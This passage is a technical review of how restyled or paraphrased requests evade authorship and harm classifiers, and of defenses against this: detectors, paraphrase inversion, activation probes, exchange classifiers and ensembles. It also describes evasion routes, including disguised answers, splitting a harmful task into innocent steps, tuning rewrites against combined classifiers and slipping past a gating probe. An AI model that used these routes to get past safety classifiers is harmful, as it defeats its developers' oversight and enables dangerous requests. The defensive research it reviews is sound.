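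Most of the features that revealed disguise were function words and informal spellings. Disguised texts contained more of "alot", "theres", "cuz", "near" and "lots", and imitations more of "beneath", "atop" and "she". Some of these words probably come from the task. Writers need "near" and "there are" to describe a neighbourhood whether or not they are disguising their style, and the imitations had to be in the third person. Afroz and colleagues replied that the classifier did equally well without features tied to content. But function words also vary with the kind of document, and the researchers had no undisguised neighbourhood descriptions for comparison. The same gap weakened the original experiment on disguise.

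The classifier did worse on disguised writing from outside its training data. When Afroz and colleagues tested it on winning entries from contests to imitate Hemingway and Faulkner, it recognised 57.1% as imitations. It flagged only 14% of the posts on the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", which was below its error rate. Ordinary authorship attribution worked better on the blog, assigning 54% of the posts to their real author. He had kept up the invented voice for years, whereas the training texts had taken their writers an hour at most.

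A smaller experiment on the same collection of texts had more false alarms. In a 2012 study described in a survey by Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), Patrick Juola's software correctly classified five of six disguised documents and 22 of 28 honest ones. Six of its 11 alarms were therefore false, even though more than a sixth of the documents were disguised.

### Recognising awkward edits by software

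Restyling software leaves different traces. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood and colleagues used a three-step method to look for words that a language model rates as improbable, such as the "wrench" that Mutant-X substituted for "toolbox".

1. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on its context. GPT-2 uses only the preceding words, so the probability of word $i$ is $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$, while BERT uses the words on both sides. The researchers also tried replacing the probability with the word's rank in the model's list of likely words.
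2. The program condenses these values into a description of the whole text. One version records what share of the words falls into each range of values. Another sorts the values, plots them as a curve and feeds the picture to an image-recognition network, which captures the curve's shape. A steep drop means that the text contains many unexpected words.
3. A classifier trained on original and obfuscated texts by five authors uses the description to judge texts by five others.

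Two language models in two sizes each, two kinds of value, four descriptions and five training algorithms gave 160 combinations. The table shows the best one for each collection. The obfuscated texts came from Mutant-X and two programs from the PAN competitions, and the "successful" ones had misled an authorship classifier.

| Texts | Share of flags that were correct | Obfuscated texts caught | F1 |
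|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, all obfuscated | 100% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Essays, successful only | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Blogs, all obfuscated | 85% | 71% | 0.77 |
| Blogs, successful only | 82% | 83% | 0.83 |

The detectors, whose F1 averaged 0.87, caught 82% of the obfuscated texts on average and wrongly flagged about 2% of the original blog posts. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each detector by its score on the test texts. Half of the 160 combinations averaged an F1 of no more than about 0.72.

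Successful rewrites were easier to catch on both collections, perhaps because they changed the text more. Detection error rates also varied by obfuscator, averaging 7% for DS-PAN (which makes large changes by fixed rules), 48% for a program that pushes style towards the average, and 72% for Mutant-X. The features that Afroz and colleagues used to detect human disguise did poorly on these machine edits, with F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.71. An investigator could combine detection with adversarial training by sending flagged texts to a classifier retrained on obfuscated ones.

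### Detecting fluent rewrites

Language models now rewrite text without such awkward substitutions, so a detector that flags improbable words should miss their output. But their fluency can itself be a clue, because many AI-text detectors flag wording to which a language model assigns unusually high probability.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested whether such detectors flag rewritten text. They had four small language models rewrite 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages). The same models also wrote new texts and then rewrote those. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals. The table shows what three of the five detectors caught. The other two caught less than 3% of everything.

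| Detector | Written by a model | Written and rewritten by a model | Written by a person, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

A harmful request that a person writes and a chatbot restyles belongs in the last column. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) found the same contrast across 11 detectors. The models also changed the human texts more than their own, so Perrone and Romano cannot attribute the whole gap to who wrote the original.

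Detectors designed for edited text do much better. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three models edit 1,000 human documents in many ways, producing about 273,000 versions. A classifier with 14 style features separated edited from human text with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5. EditLens, a language model trained to detect AI editing, reached 0.97 and caught 91% of edited texts at a 5% false positive rate. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for signs of AI editing and had an F1 of 0.916 for sorting texts into human, edited and machine-written.

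Fluent rewriting is therefore still detectable, at least by a detector trained on it. But the test conditions favoured EditLens, because Shan and colleagues took their editing instructions from its developers and used long English texts such as encyclopedia articles. Requests to a chatbot are usually short, and Han, Xu and Cai (2026) note in *When Less is More* that existing detectors generally do better on longer texts. A rewriter can also ask for an unusual register, as Galat and Rizoiu did with period prose. Human reviewers may be little help. In an experiment described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), people judging paraphrases by GPT-3, a model from 2020, averaged only 53% accuracy.

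### From an unusual style to a harmful request

Even a good detector of restyling would make a poor detector of harm, because nearly all the chatbot users whose messages it flagged would want something harmless. They might have used translation software, asked a language model to polish a draft, written in dialect or imitated a character for fun. Detecting restyling is more useful to an investigator with a disputed letter, who already has a reason to care whether its author was trying to hide their identity.

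Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and restyled, and the other 99,900 are harmless. A detector that flags 87% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones raises 87 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. The table compares this with two cases that use the measured rates for Fast-DetectGPT and EditLens. In the last row, a tenth of the harmless requests have also been through a language model.

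| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% caught, 5% false positives | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT: 30.8% caught, 1% false positives | 31 | 999 | 3.0% |
| EditLens: 91% caught, 5% false positives, a tenth of harmless requests restyled | 91 | 13,586 | 0.7% |

The last row is the most realistic, and a more accurate detector would not improve it much. About 9,100 of its 13,586 false alarms are texts that the detector correctly identified as restyled. They count as false alarms only because they are harmless and the developer is looking for harmful text.

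### Who gets flagged

These false alarms would affect some writers more than others. Several of the words that indicated disguise in Afroz and colleagues' experiment, including "cuz", "alot" and "havent", are ordinary informal spellings. Someone who always writes that way would seem to be disguising their style. The people recruited online for that experiment were all native English speakers with a college education, so its low false positive rate is weak evidence of how often other writers would be wrongly flagged.

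A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. If a tenth of users write in a dialect that a detector wrongly flags 32% of the time, and it wrongly flags everyone else 2% of the time, its overall false positive rate is still 5%. Perrone and Romano chose their 1% limit partly because of such concerns, citing 2023 research by Liang and colleagues on bias against non-native English writers. A strict limit reduces the number of people affected, but one group can still receive far more than its share of the remaining false flags. The remedy is to measure the rate separately for each group, on text its members wrote. Testing on a language model's imitation of a dialect could instead measure how the detector responds to the model's writing.

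Harm classifiers can burden users in a similar way even without a separate detector. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, TS-Guard blocked far more actions after a hotel request in Turkish than after the same request in English. A flag that treated unusual style as evidence of harm would build that error into the system by design.

### Reversing a known obfuscator

Undoing the restyling avoids this problem because it changes the text the classifier reads without treating the writer as a suspect. *Secure Obfuscation of Authoring Style* (Le, Safavi-Naini and Galib, 2015) showed that an investigator can sometimes trace a disguised document back to its author if the obfuscator is predictable.

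They first attacked Kacmarcik and Gamon's method, in which a writer moves the count of each revealing word towards the author whose rate is farthest away. An investigator with the same collection of texts can repeat the calculation. If one candidate's usual rates are the farthest from the disguised document's on every revealing word, that candidate is the author.

Anonymouth, the program that suggests edits for a writer to make by hand, took a little more work. For each feature, such as average sentence length, it groups the other authors' values into clusters. It then scores each cluster by

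$$W = n\,(c - u)$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the cluster, $c$ is their average and $u$ is the writer's own value. The program tells the writer to aim for the average of the cluster with the highest score. Le and colleagues worked out which targets the program could have set for each of ten candidates, and ranked the candidates by how close the disguised document came to their targets. The true author was among the top two in 14 of 32 cases, or 44%, compared with 20% for guessing.

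This attack has a modest effect and depends on knowing both the program and the texts it used. The program's clustering starts from random values, which already makes the result harder to predict, and Le and colleagues propose choosing targets at random as a defense. People restyling harmful requests are even less predictable, since they can choose any rewriter and edit its output.

A harm classifier can work with any version of the text that has the same meaning and a style it handles well, even if the wording differs from the original.

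### Inverting paraphrases

In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) tried to reverse rewriting without knowing exactly how it was done. They had language models paraphrase a large collection of texts, then trained another model, Mistral-7B, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. This works to some extent because each model paraphrases in consistent ways that another model can learn.

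A detector first checks whether a text is a paraphrase. If so, the inversion model produces 100 possible originals, and the program keeps the one whose style differs most from the input. An AI-text detector then classifies that version. The researchers tested seven such detectors on Reddit comments, scientific abstracts and film reviews. They reported an average relative improvement of 22%, with the average AUC rising from 0.70 to 0.82. RADAR improved least because it already did well on two of the three collections.

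The results were worse for human-written text. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared the style of each recovered text with the original on a scale where 1 means identical. For paraphrases of human writing, a single inversion raised the style similarity only from 0.51 to 0.54 and slightly lowered the similarity in meaning. The best of 100 inversions reached 0.70, but identifying it required the original. The model generalized to paraphrases by GPT-4, which it had not seen in training, though these had kept more of the original wording.

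In the same experiment, the paraphrase detector was unreliable on scientific abstracts, with an F1 of 0.67, yet six of the seven AI-text detectors did at least as well there with the full procedure as without it. False alarms did little harm because the inversion model made few changes to text that nobody had paraphrased. Missed paraphrases went to the AI-text detector unchanged, as they would have without the procedure. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore recommend a detector that catches as many paraphrases as possible, even with extra false alarms. A system that blocks whatever it flags needs a detector with few false alarms, even if it misses more paraphrases.

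The inversion experiments did not include harm classifiers. Inversion recovered the least when a person had written the original text, as is true of most paraphrased requests to a chatbot.

### Rewriting requests into plain language

A simpler approach to detecting harm is to have a language model restate each request in plain language, then give the restatement to the classifier. Requests written in slang, verse or old-fashioned prose would all reach the classifier in one familiar style, and the developer would not need pairs of originals and paraphrases.

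Two earlier experiments suggest that undoing the restyling could help. Every guard in Karne's tests flagged more direct requests than indirect ones, so a rewriter that perfectly turned indirect requests into direct ones would reduce misses. Rewording can also remove false alarms. In *False Sense of Security*, the probes passed most of the harmless requests phrased like harmful ones only after GPT-4o reworded them.

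Neither experiment tested the full procedure. Karne's direct versions stated an aim that the indirect ones only implied, and a rewriter would have to guess that aim. If it guesses too readily, it will attribute a harmful aim to an innocent person. It might also make harmless requests blunter, which is risky with a guard like Qwen3Guard that responds to bluntness itself. The false positive rate has to be measured on harmless requests that have been through the rewriter, since a threshold set on the originals may not suit the rewritten versions.

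Rewriting can also remove signs of harm. A summary of a long request may drop the one sentence that matters, and a model trained to be polite may soften a threat. Pinneri and Louizos found that even a slight change of meaning can shift a guard's score a lot. One pass is the sensible limit, because further passes distort the meaning more. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a small model rewrote machine-written texts three times to make them sound human, and measured event preservation was only 13.1%. Zha and colleagues found that human texts moved steadily further from their original meaning over ten rounds of paraphrasing.

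For some policies, the classifier needs the original text, even if the plain-language version is perfect. In harassment, for example, the insult may lie in the wording.

Rewriting requests before classifying them adds considerable delay. In Waibl and colleagues' comparison, the best prompted general model took almost four times as long per request as the best dedicated guard. Running a general model as rewriter and then a guard would take roughly the sum of the two times, and possibly more, because a restatement is longer than a verdict. The rewriter also has to interpret the request well enough to restate it. If it can, the developer could simply use it to classify the request as harmful or not. Rewriting is worthwhile only if it beats that simpler system on the same texts, so it makes sense to run that comparison first. Rewriting might do better where the guard has had much better training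 in the policy than the general model has, or where reviewers need a readable version of a request in a language they don't know.

### What to do with a flag

A flag for restyling is useful for choosing which texts to check more closely. In the example with 87 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, the flagged requests are about 5% of the traffic, and harmful requests are 17 times as common among them as in all traffic. Suppose the developer sends the flagged requests to a slower, stronger classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 78 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, using about a twentieth of the compute needed to run it on everything. Users whose harmless requests weren't blocked would notice at most a short delay.

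The 1% figure is doubtful because the stronger classifier may make more errors on unusual text than on ordinary text. The developer therefore has to measure its errors on flagged requests, separately for dialect speakers and people writing in a second language. If a large share of ordinary users polish their requests with a language model, the flagged group also grows quickly, as it did in the EditLens example, and the savings shrink.

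Inversion suits the narrower case where many people use the same rewriting program and the developer can run it to produce training pairs. Given its cost, plain-language rewriting is better suited to the small flagged group than to all traffic. It is also better suited to policies about dangerous content, where tone does not affect the label. Reviewers who read a sample of the flagged requests that the stronger classifier passes will find styles that the developer had not thought of, and can add those to the next round of training.

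## Changing what the classifier reads and combining classifiers

A developer can look for evidence that rewriting leaves intact, instead of detecting or undoing the rewriting. The classifier can use this evidence in place of the wording, or a second classifier can use it while the first still reads the wording. Authorship researchers began by asking which features of style people fail to disguise.

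### Which features survive disguise

Juola and Vescovi (2011), in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, tested 1,080 methods of identifying who wrote essays in which 12 of Brennan and Greenstadt's first volunteers had hidden their style. Each method combined one of 15 kinds of feature, one of nine algorithms and one of eight ways of cleaning the text, such as removing punctuation. Random guessing would identify the right author 8.3% of the time.

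| Features | Average share of authors named correctly |
|---|---|
| Three-character sequences | 21.3% |
| Two-character sequences | 16.1% |
| Parts of speech | 12.0% |
| Function words from a study of the *Federalist Papers* | 11.6% |
| Whole words | 7.9% |
| Words of two or three letters | 3.9% |
| All 1,080 combinations | 9.9% |

Juola and Vescovi suggest that writers can easily choose different words but can't easily control how often particular letters occur together. For example, an editor can ask for American spelling but can't reasonably ask for fewer e's.

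The best of the 1,080 combinations named five of the 12 authors, or 42%, but this could be luck. A method that guesses has about a 0.2% chance of naming five or more, so 1,080 independent guessers would produce about two such scores. Seven combinations scored this well, but all seven compared three-character sequences and picked the author of the most similar text, so a lucky result for one would probably be a lucky result for all. The number of different methods was also well below 1,080, because two pairs of the nine algorithms have identical averages in every column of the results.

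The 21.3% average is fairer than the 42% because it includes the combinations that did badly. It still amounts to only 2.6 essays out of 12, and guessing would get one. If someone guessed all 12 authors at random 15 times, once for each kind of feature, the chance of getting three or more right at least once would be about two in three. Juola and Vescovi found no method that beat chance by a statistically significant margin, although they describe many of the methods as effective in their abstract. Juola later counted the tests as a failure in *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (2012). Character sequences also lost their advantage when the same people imitated Cormac McCarthy. Accuracy was then 3.4% with character features and 3.8% with word features, both below chance.

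Character sequences are worth trying, but 12 essays are too few to show that they survive disguise. Which features survive also depends on who or what rewrites the text. The synonym-based classifier that withstood translation did no better than guessing when people disguised their own writing.

### Training a representation to ignore topic

A neural network can learn which features to use. In contrastive learning, the network turns each text into a list of numbers, and training brings texts by the same author closer together and moves texts by different authors apart. For a text $a$, another text $p$ by the same author and texts $n_j$ by other people, a typical penalty is

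$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(a,n_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how heavily the most similar texts count. If both of an author's texts are about football, the network can reduce the penalty by recognising football. To discourage this, developers pair texts by one author on different topics and contrast them with other people's texts on the same topic.

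The resulting representations still depend partly on what a text is about and where it appeared. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites research finding that signs of authorship did not always carry over between journalists' articles and their tweets. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar problem in text written by language models. Its classifiers had to identify which of five model families wrote a text, so guessing would score 20%.

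| Method | Familiar subjects and versions | New subjects | New model versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (contrastive learning) | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

The contrastive method lost five points when the subjects changed from news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and reviews to patents and technical questions. The instructions to the models also changed, so the subject may not explain the whole loss. The method lost 29 points when newer versions of the same models wrote the texts.

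ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' own method, lost less. It learns the style of each family's text and estimates which family would be most likely to produce each token. It also limits each token's contribution, so that a few telltale words cannot determine the result. These experiments changed the subject and the author but did not include restyled text.

A harm classifier needs the opposite training pairs. The network should place the same request written in two styles close together, and a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject and in the same style far apart. Without the second kind of pair, a network trained only to separate harmful chemistry requests from harmless cookery requests may place every chemistry question near the harmful ones.

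### Structure and stated facts

A text also has a structure, which rewriting usually changes less than its wording. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, tried to identify AI-written company blog posts from structure alone. He collected 2,250 posts from before ChatGPT and had five language models write their own versions from summaries. Another language model then answered 203 fixed questions about each post. Of these, 176 were about structure, such as whether the post gave its thesis before the first section, and 27 were about style. Classifiers trained on the answers had the following F1 scores, out of 100.

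| Questions used | Original posts | Reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| Style | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Both | 98.0 | 97.3 |

Structure survived the rewording, but so did style, which the rewording should have disrupted, so the test was weak. Each model had edited its own posts to remove typical AI phrasing while keeping every claim. Madler reports that 73% of the 13-word sequences in a post no longer appeared word for word. However, one changed word breaks every sequence that contains it, so changing about one word in ten at random would produce that figure. In a sample of 20 posts, rewording changed 16.0% of the answers to the questions, but asking the questions again about an unchanged post changed 10.9%.

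The main comparison also leaves out the detectors that work on individual words, which scored up to 100 on the original posts, so it does not show that structure survives rewriting better than wording does. Madler sells a product for improving how web pages rank in AI search, though he has published the code and the questions. A writer who knew the questions could change the structure too. Nine of the features were enough to score 90.1, and several of them concern habits that a prompt could forbid, such as restating the thesis at the end.

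Facts are harder to remove because they are part of the content. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, from about 89,000 candidates. A language model first summarised what each person had revealed about their jobs, education and interests. An embedding similarity search then found the 100 closest accounts, and two further models picked the most likely one and judged whether it matched.

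The researchers set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. At that setting, it identified 45.1% of the people, compared with 4.4% for the embedding search alone and 0.1% for an older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages. The older method did not use writing style, so the comparison doesn't show whether facts or style identify people better. These people were also easier to find than most, because they had linked their own accounts before the researchers removed the links. Lermen and colleagues did not restyle the posts, but changing the style would not remove a job history.

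A classifier for dangerous instructions could similarly extract the substance, quantity, target or procedure that a request mentions and judge those. It would still miss requests that omit these details, but the chatbot's answer is the obvious place to look for them.

### Judging the request together with the answer

Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier the request and the answer together because people were disguising the answers, for instance by having the chatbot call chemicals "food flavorings". Such an answer looks harmless without the request. The resulting exchange classifier scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the answer appears.

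This approach suits restyled requests because putting a request into verse does not by itself put the answer into verse. A rewriter can also ask for a disguised answer, but this tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between these results suggests that somebody may find a disguise that lowers accuracy much less.

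The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than separate classifiers for requests and answers. The fall in successful attacks may be due to chance. If attacks had succeeded at the same rate as on the older system, the 226,000 attempts on the new one would have produced about four successes instead of two, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The mechanism is a stronger reason to read both texts together than those counts are.

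Reading the answer does not help when the user's own message is the harm, as with a threat posted on social media.

### Reading the chatbot's internal activity

A chatbot's model has to work out what a restyled request means before it can answer. A probe tries to use that work. Cunningham and colleagues' probe takes the activity $\psi_t$ in all the model's layers at token $t$ and computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

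where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability of harm. The model has already computed $\psi_t$, so the probe costs almost nothing. In one example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe scores every token. A harmful and a harmless exchange may open with the same words, which would get contradictory labels. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful, so that a harmless opening hardly counted. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks.

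They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by people whose attacks had not been used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Internal activity also contains surface information, and a probe can learn that instead, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* apparently did. Anthropic's training data included many rewritten requests, which may explain why its probe did better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A probe has to be retrained for every new chatbot model, and only someone with access to the model's internals can build one.

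### Measuring distance from harmless requests

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, changed the representation in another way. Their detector, HyPE, screens requests to image generators. It uses a text encoder that another team had trained on safe and unsafe descriptions, which places them in hyperbolic space. This is a curved geometry with much more room far from the centre than ordinary space has, which suits branching categories. Harmless requests cluster near the centre $c_0$, and harmful ones lie farther out. HyPE flags a request with position $e$ if

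$$d(e, c_0) > R$$

The radius $R$ is the only number that HyPE itself learns, and it learns it from harmless requests alone.

Maljkovic and colleagues tested HyPE with the style-transfer attack that Qi and colleagues had used on hate-speech detectors. They ran the attack separately against each detector, at two strengths that set how much of a request the software paraphrased. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each detector caught.

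| Detector | As written | 40% paraphrased | 60% paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 58% |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 0% | 0% |

HyPE remained the best of the five, but its 18-point lead over NSFW-Classifier shrank to two points and then one. Of HyPE's flags, 97% were still correct, compared with 65% and 62% for NSFW-Classifier. On two other collections, 27% to 65% of attacks on HyPE succeeded.

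Some of those successful requests may no longer have been harmful, since the results include no check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. In another test, Maljkovic and colleagues let a search program use HyPE's encoder and radius directly. As they gave evasion more weight in the search, the share of requests HyPE caught fell from 99% to 12%, but the requests became garbled and the images they produced became less harmful. The researchers concluded that evading HyPE means giving up the harmful content. That may be right, but they based it on sample images and did not measure how much harm remained.

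HyPE has a more serious weakness: it flags many harmless requests in other languages. When software translated the main test set into Spanish, HyPE still caught 90% of the harmful requests, but only 73% of its flags were correct. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that means it flagged about a third of the harmless ones, up from 2% in English. It flagged 29% of the harmless requests in French and 24% in Italian. A detector that flags whatever lies far from familiar harmless text can easily mistake an unfamiliar style for harm. Including harmless requests in many styles and languages when setting the radius would reduce the false alarms, but HyPE would probably miss more harmful requests.

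### When a second classifier helps

A second classifier helps only if it is right about texts that the first gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either flags it. The pair misses 1% if their misses are independent, but still misses 10% if they miss the same requests. Either way, the second classifier can add false alarms.

Averaging the two scores avoids some of those false alarms. If the random errors in both scores have variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in the average has variance

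$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Independent errors ($\rho = 0$) halve the variance, while identical errors ($\rho = 1$) leave it unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They compared pairs of classifiers at thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining their probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with a smaller language model helped only modestly, although that pair cost more to run. On attacks, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller model's, even though all three had similar training data. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

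Different classifiers' errors are rarely fully independent. In Madler's test on 1,740 original posts, the structure classifier made 29 errors and the style classifier made 101, with nine in common. Independent errors would have overlapped on fewer than two posts, so some posts were hard for both classifiers, although Madler calls the two sets of errors nearly disjoint. The style classifier still correctly classified 20 of the 29 posts that the structure classifier got wrong, and using both sets of features raised the score by one point. Developers need to know the overlap on restyled text, which may be different.

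Anthropic's production system combines the probe and the Haiku classifier to save compute as well. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The whole system adds only 3.5% of the compute added by the researchers' rebuilt version of the original Constitutional Classifiers. However, an exchange that the probe does not send on never reaches the classifier, so a rewriter only has to get past the probe. The probe therefore needs a low threshold and its own test on restyled text.

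A rewriter can also tune text against the whole combination of classifiers. Haroon and colleagues tuned rewrites against the vote of ten small classifiers, and those rewrites then worked better against other classifiers. Outsiders who test a deployed chatbot also tune against the whole combination, because they see only whether the system as a whole blocks them. An earlier Anthropic system passed requests from a small language-model classifier to a larger one. None of the paid testers found a single technique that got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. Experts outside that programme did find such techniques, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. Combining classifiers makes it harder to find rewrites that evade detection, but a developer should search for rewrites that evade the combined score before relying on it.

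### Pooling evidence from one user

A single request may contain too little evidence for any classifier. Authorship attribution improves with more text. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit in which the true author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% with 16. Lermen and colleagues found the same effect when they used content to link film fans' posts in different Reddit communities. At a setting where 90% of the matches were right, they linked 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

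A harm classifier could pool evidence across a user's messages by multiplying odds. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning something harmful, and a weak sign is twice as common in those users' messages as in other users' messages. If the signs are independent, ten messages that contain one multiply the odds that the user is harmful by $2^{10}$, which raises them from 1:999 to about even. Pooling may also catch a harmful task that has been split into innocent-looking requests. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got past a model's safeguards by dividing the work of identifying anonymous scientists into harmless steps.

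But the messages of one user are not independent. If a classifier wrongly treats a dialect as a weak sign of harm, someone who always writes in that dialect will show the sign in all ten messages and reach even odds without having done anything wrong. Pooling compounds this kind of error, although it removes errors that vary from message to message. The pooled signal should therefore depend on what a user asks for rather than how they word it, and the developer should measure false alarms per user as well as per message.

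Rewriters can adapt to pooling too. Ma and colleagues' program produces several versions of each of a user's posts and chooses among them with the whole account in view. It compares two groups of posts from the same account and prefers the version $c$ with the lowest value of

$$\alpha\, s_{\text{same}}(c) - (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{others}}(c)$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between the two groups, $s_{\text{others}}$ is the similarity to other users' posts and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They report that this makes accounts harder to link than earlier methods do as the number of posts grows. It would not hide a series of requests for the parts of one weapon.

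Pooling also reduces privacy, since someone has to keep a record of what each user wrote. Removing names from the record does not make it anonymous. Lermen and colleagues ran a language-model agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, and judged that it correctly identified nine of them. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile in related tests. A developer can reduce the risk by storing a running score instead of the messages and deleting it after a short time, but cannot tell from a score alone that five harmless requests add up to a harmful one. Keeping the text is easier to justify for a few very serious harms than for everything a policy forbids. Using style to link a person's separate accounts would be even more intrusive, and would require running authorship attribution on every user to find a few.

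### Choosing a signal

The best addition depends on why the current classifier fails, so the developer should read a sample of its misses first.

| Failure found in testing | What to add | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or oddly spaced words get through | Character sequences | Kinds of misspelling not used to choose the features |
| The verdict changes with style, though the wording is clear | A representation trained on the same requests in several styles | Styles and languages absent from training; harmless requests on the same subjects |
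| The request is vague, but the chatbot's answer is harmful | A classifier that reads both | How much of the answer appears before it stops |
| The chatbot understands a language or code that the classifier doesn't | A probe on the chatbot's internal activity | False alarms in specialist subjects |
| Different classifiers miss different restyled requests | An average of their scores | A search tuned against the average |
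| The harm is spread over several requests | Evidence pooled over one user's requests | False alarms per user, by language and dialect |

Any extra signal will catch something if the developer accepts more false alarms, so classifiers with and without the signal have to be compared at the same false positive rate. Suppose a guard misses 100 of 500 restyled harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding a probe catches 30 of those 100 but raises the rate to 1.5%. If lowering the guard's own threshold until it reaches 1.5% would catch 25 of them, the probe catches only five more than the guard could alone.

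The developer also has to avoid the problem with the 42% in Juola and Vescovi's results. A developer who tries 20 signals and keeps the best will usually see an improvement even if none of them works. Choosing the signal on one set of requests and rewriters, then testing it once on another set, avoids this problem.
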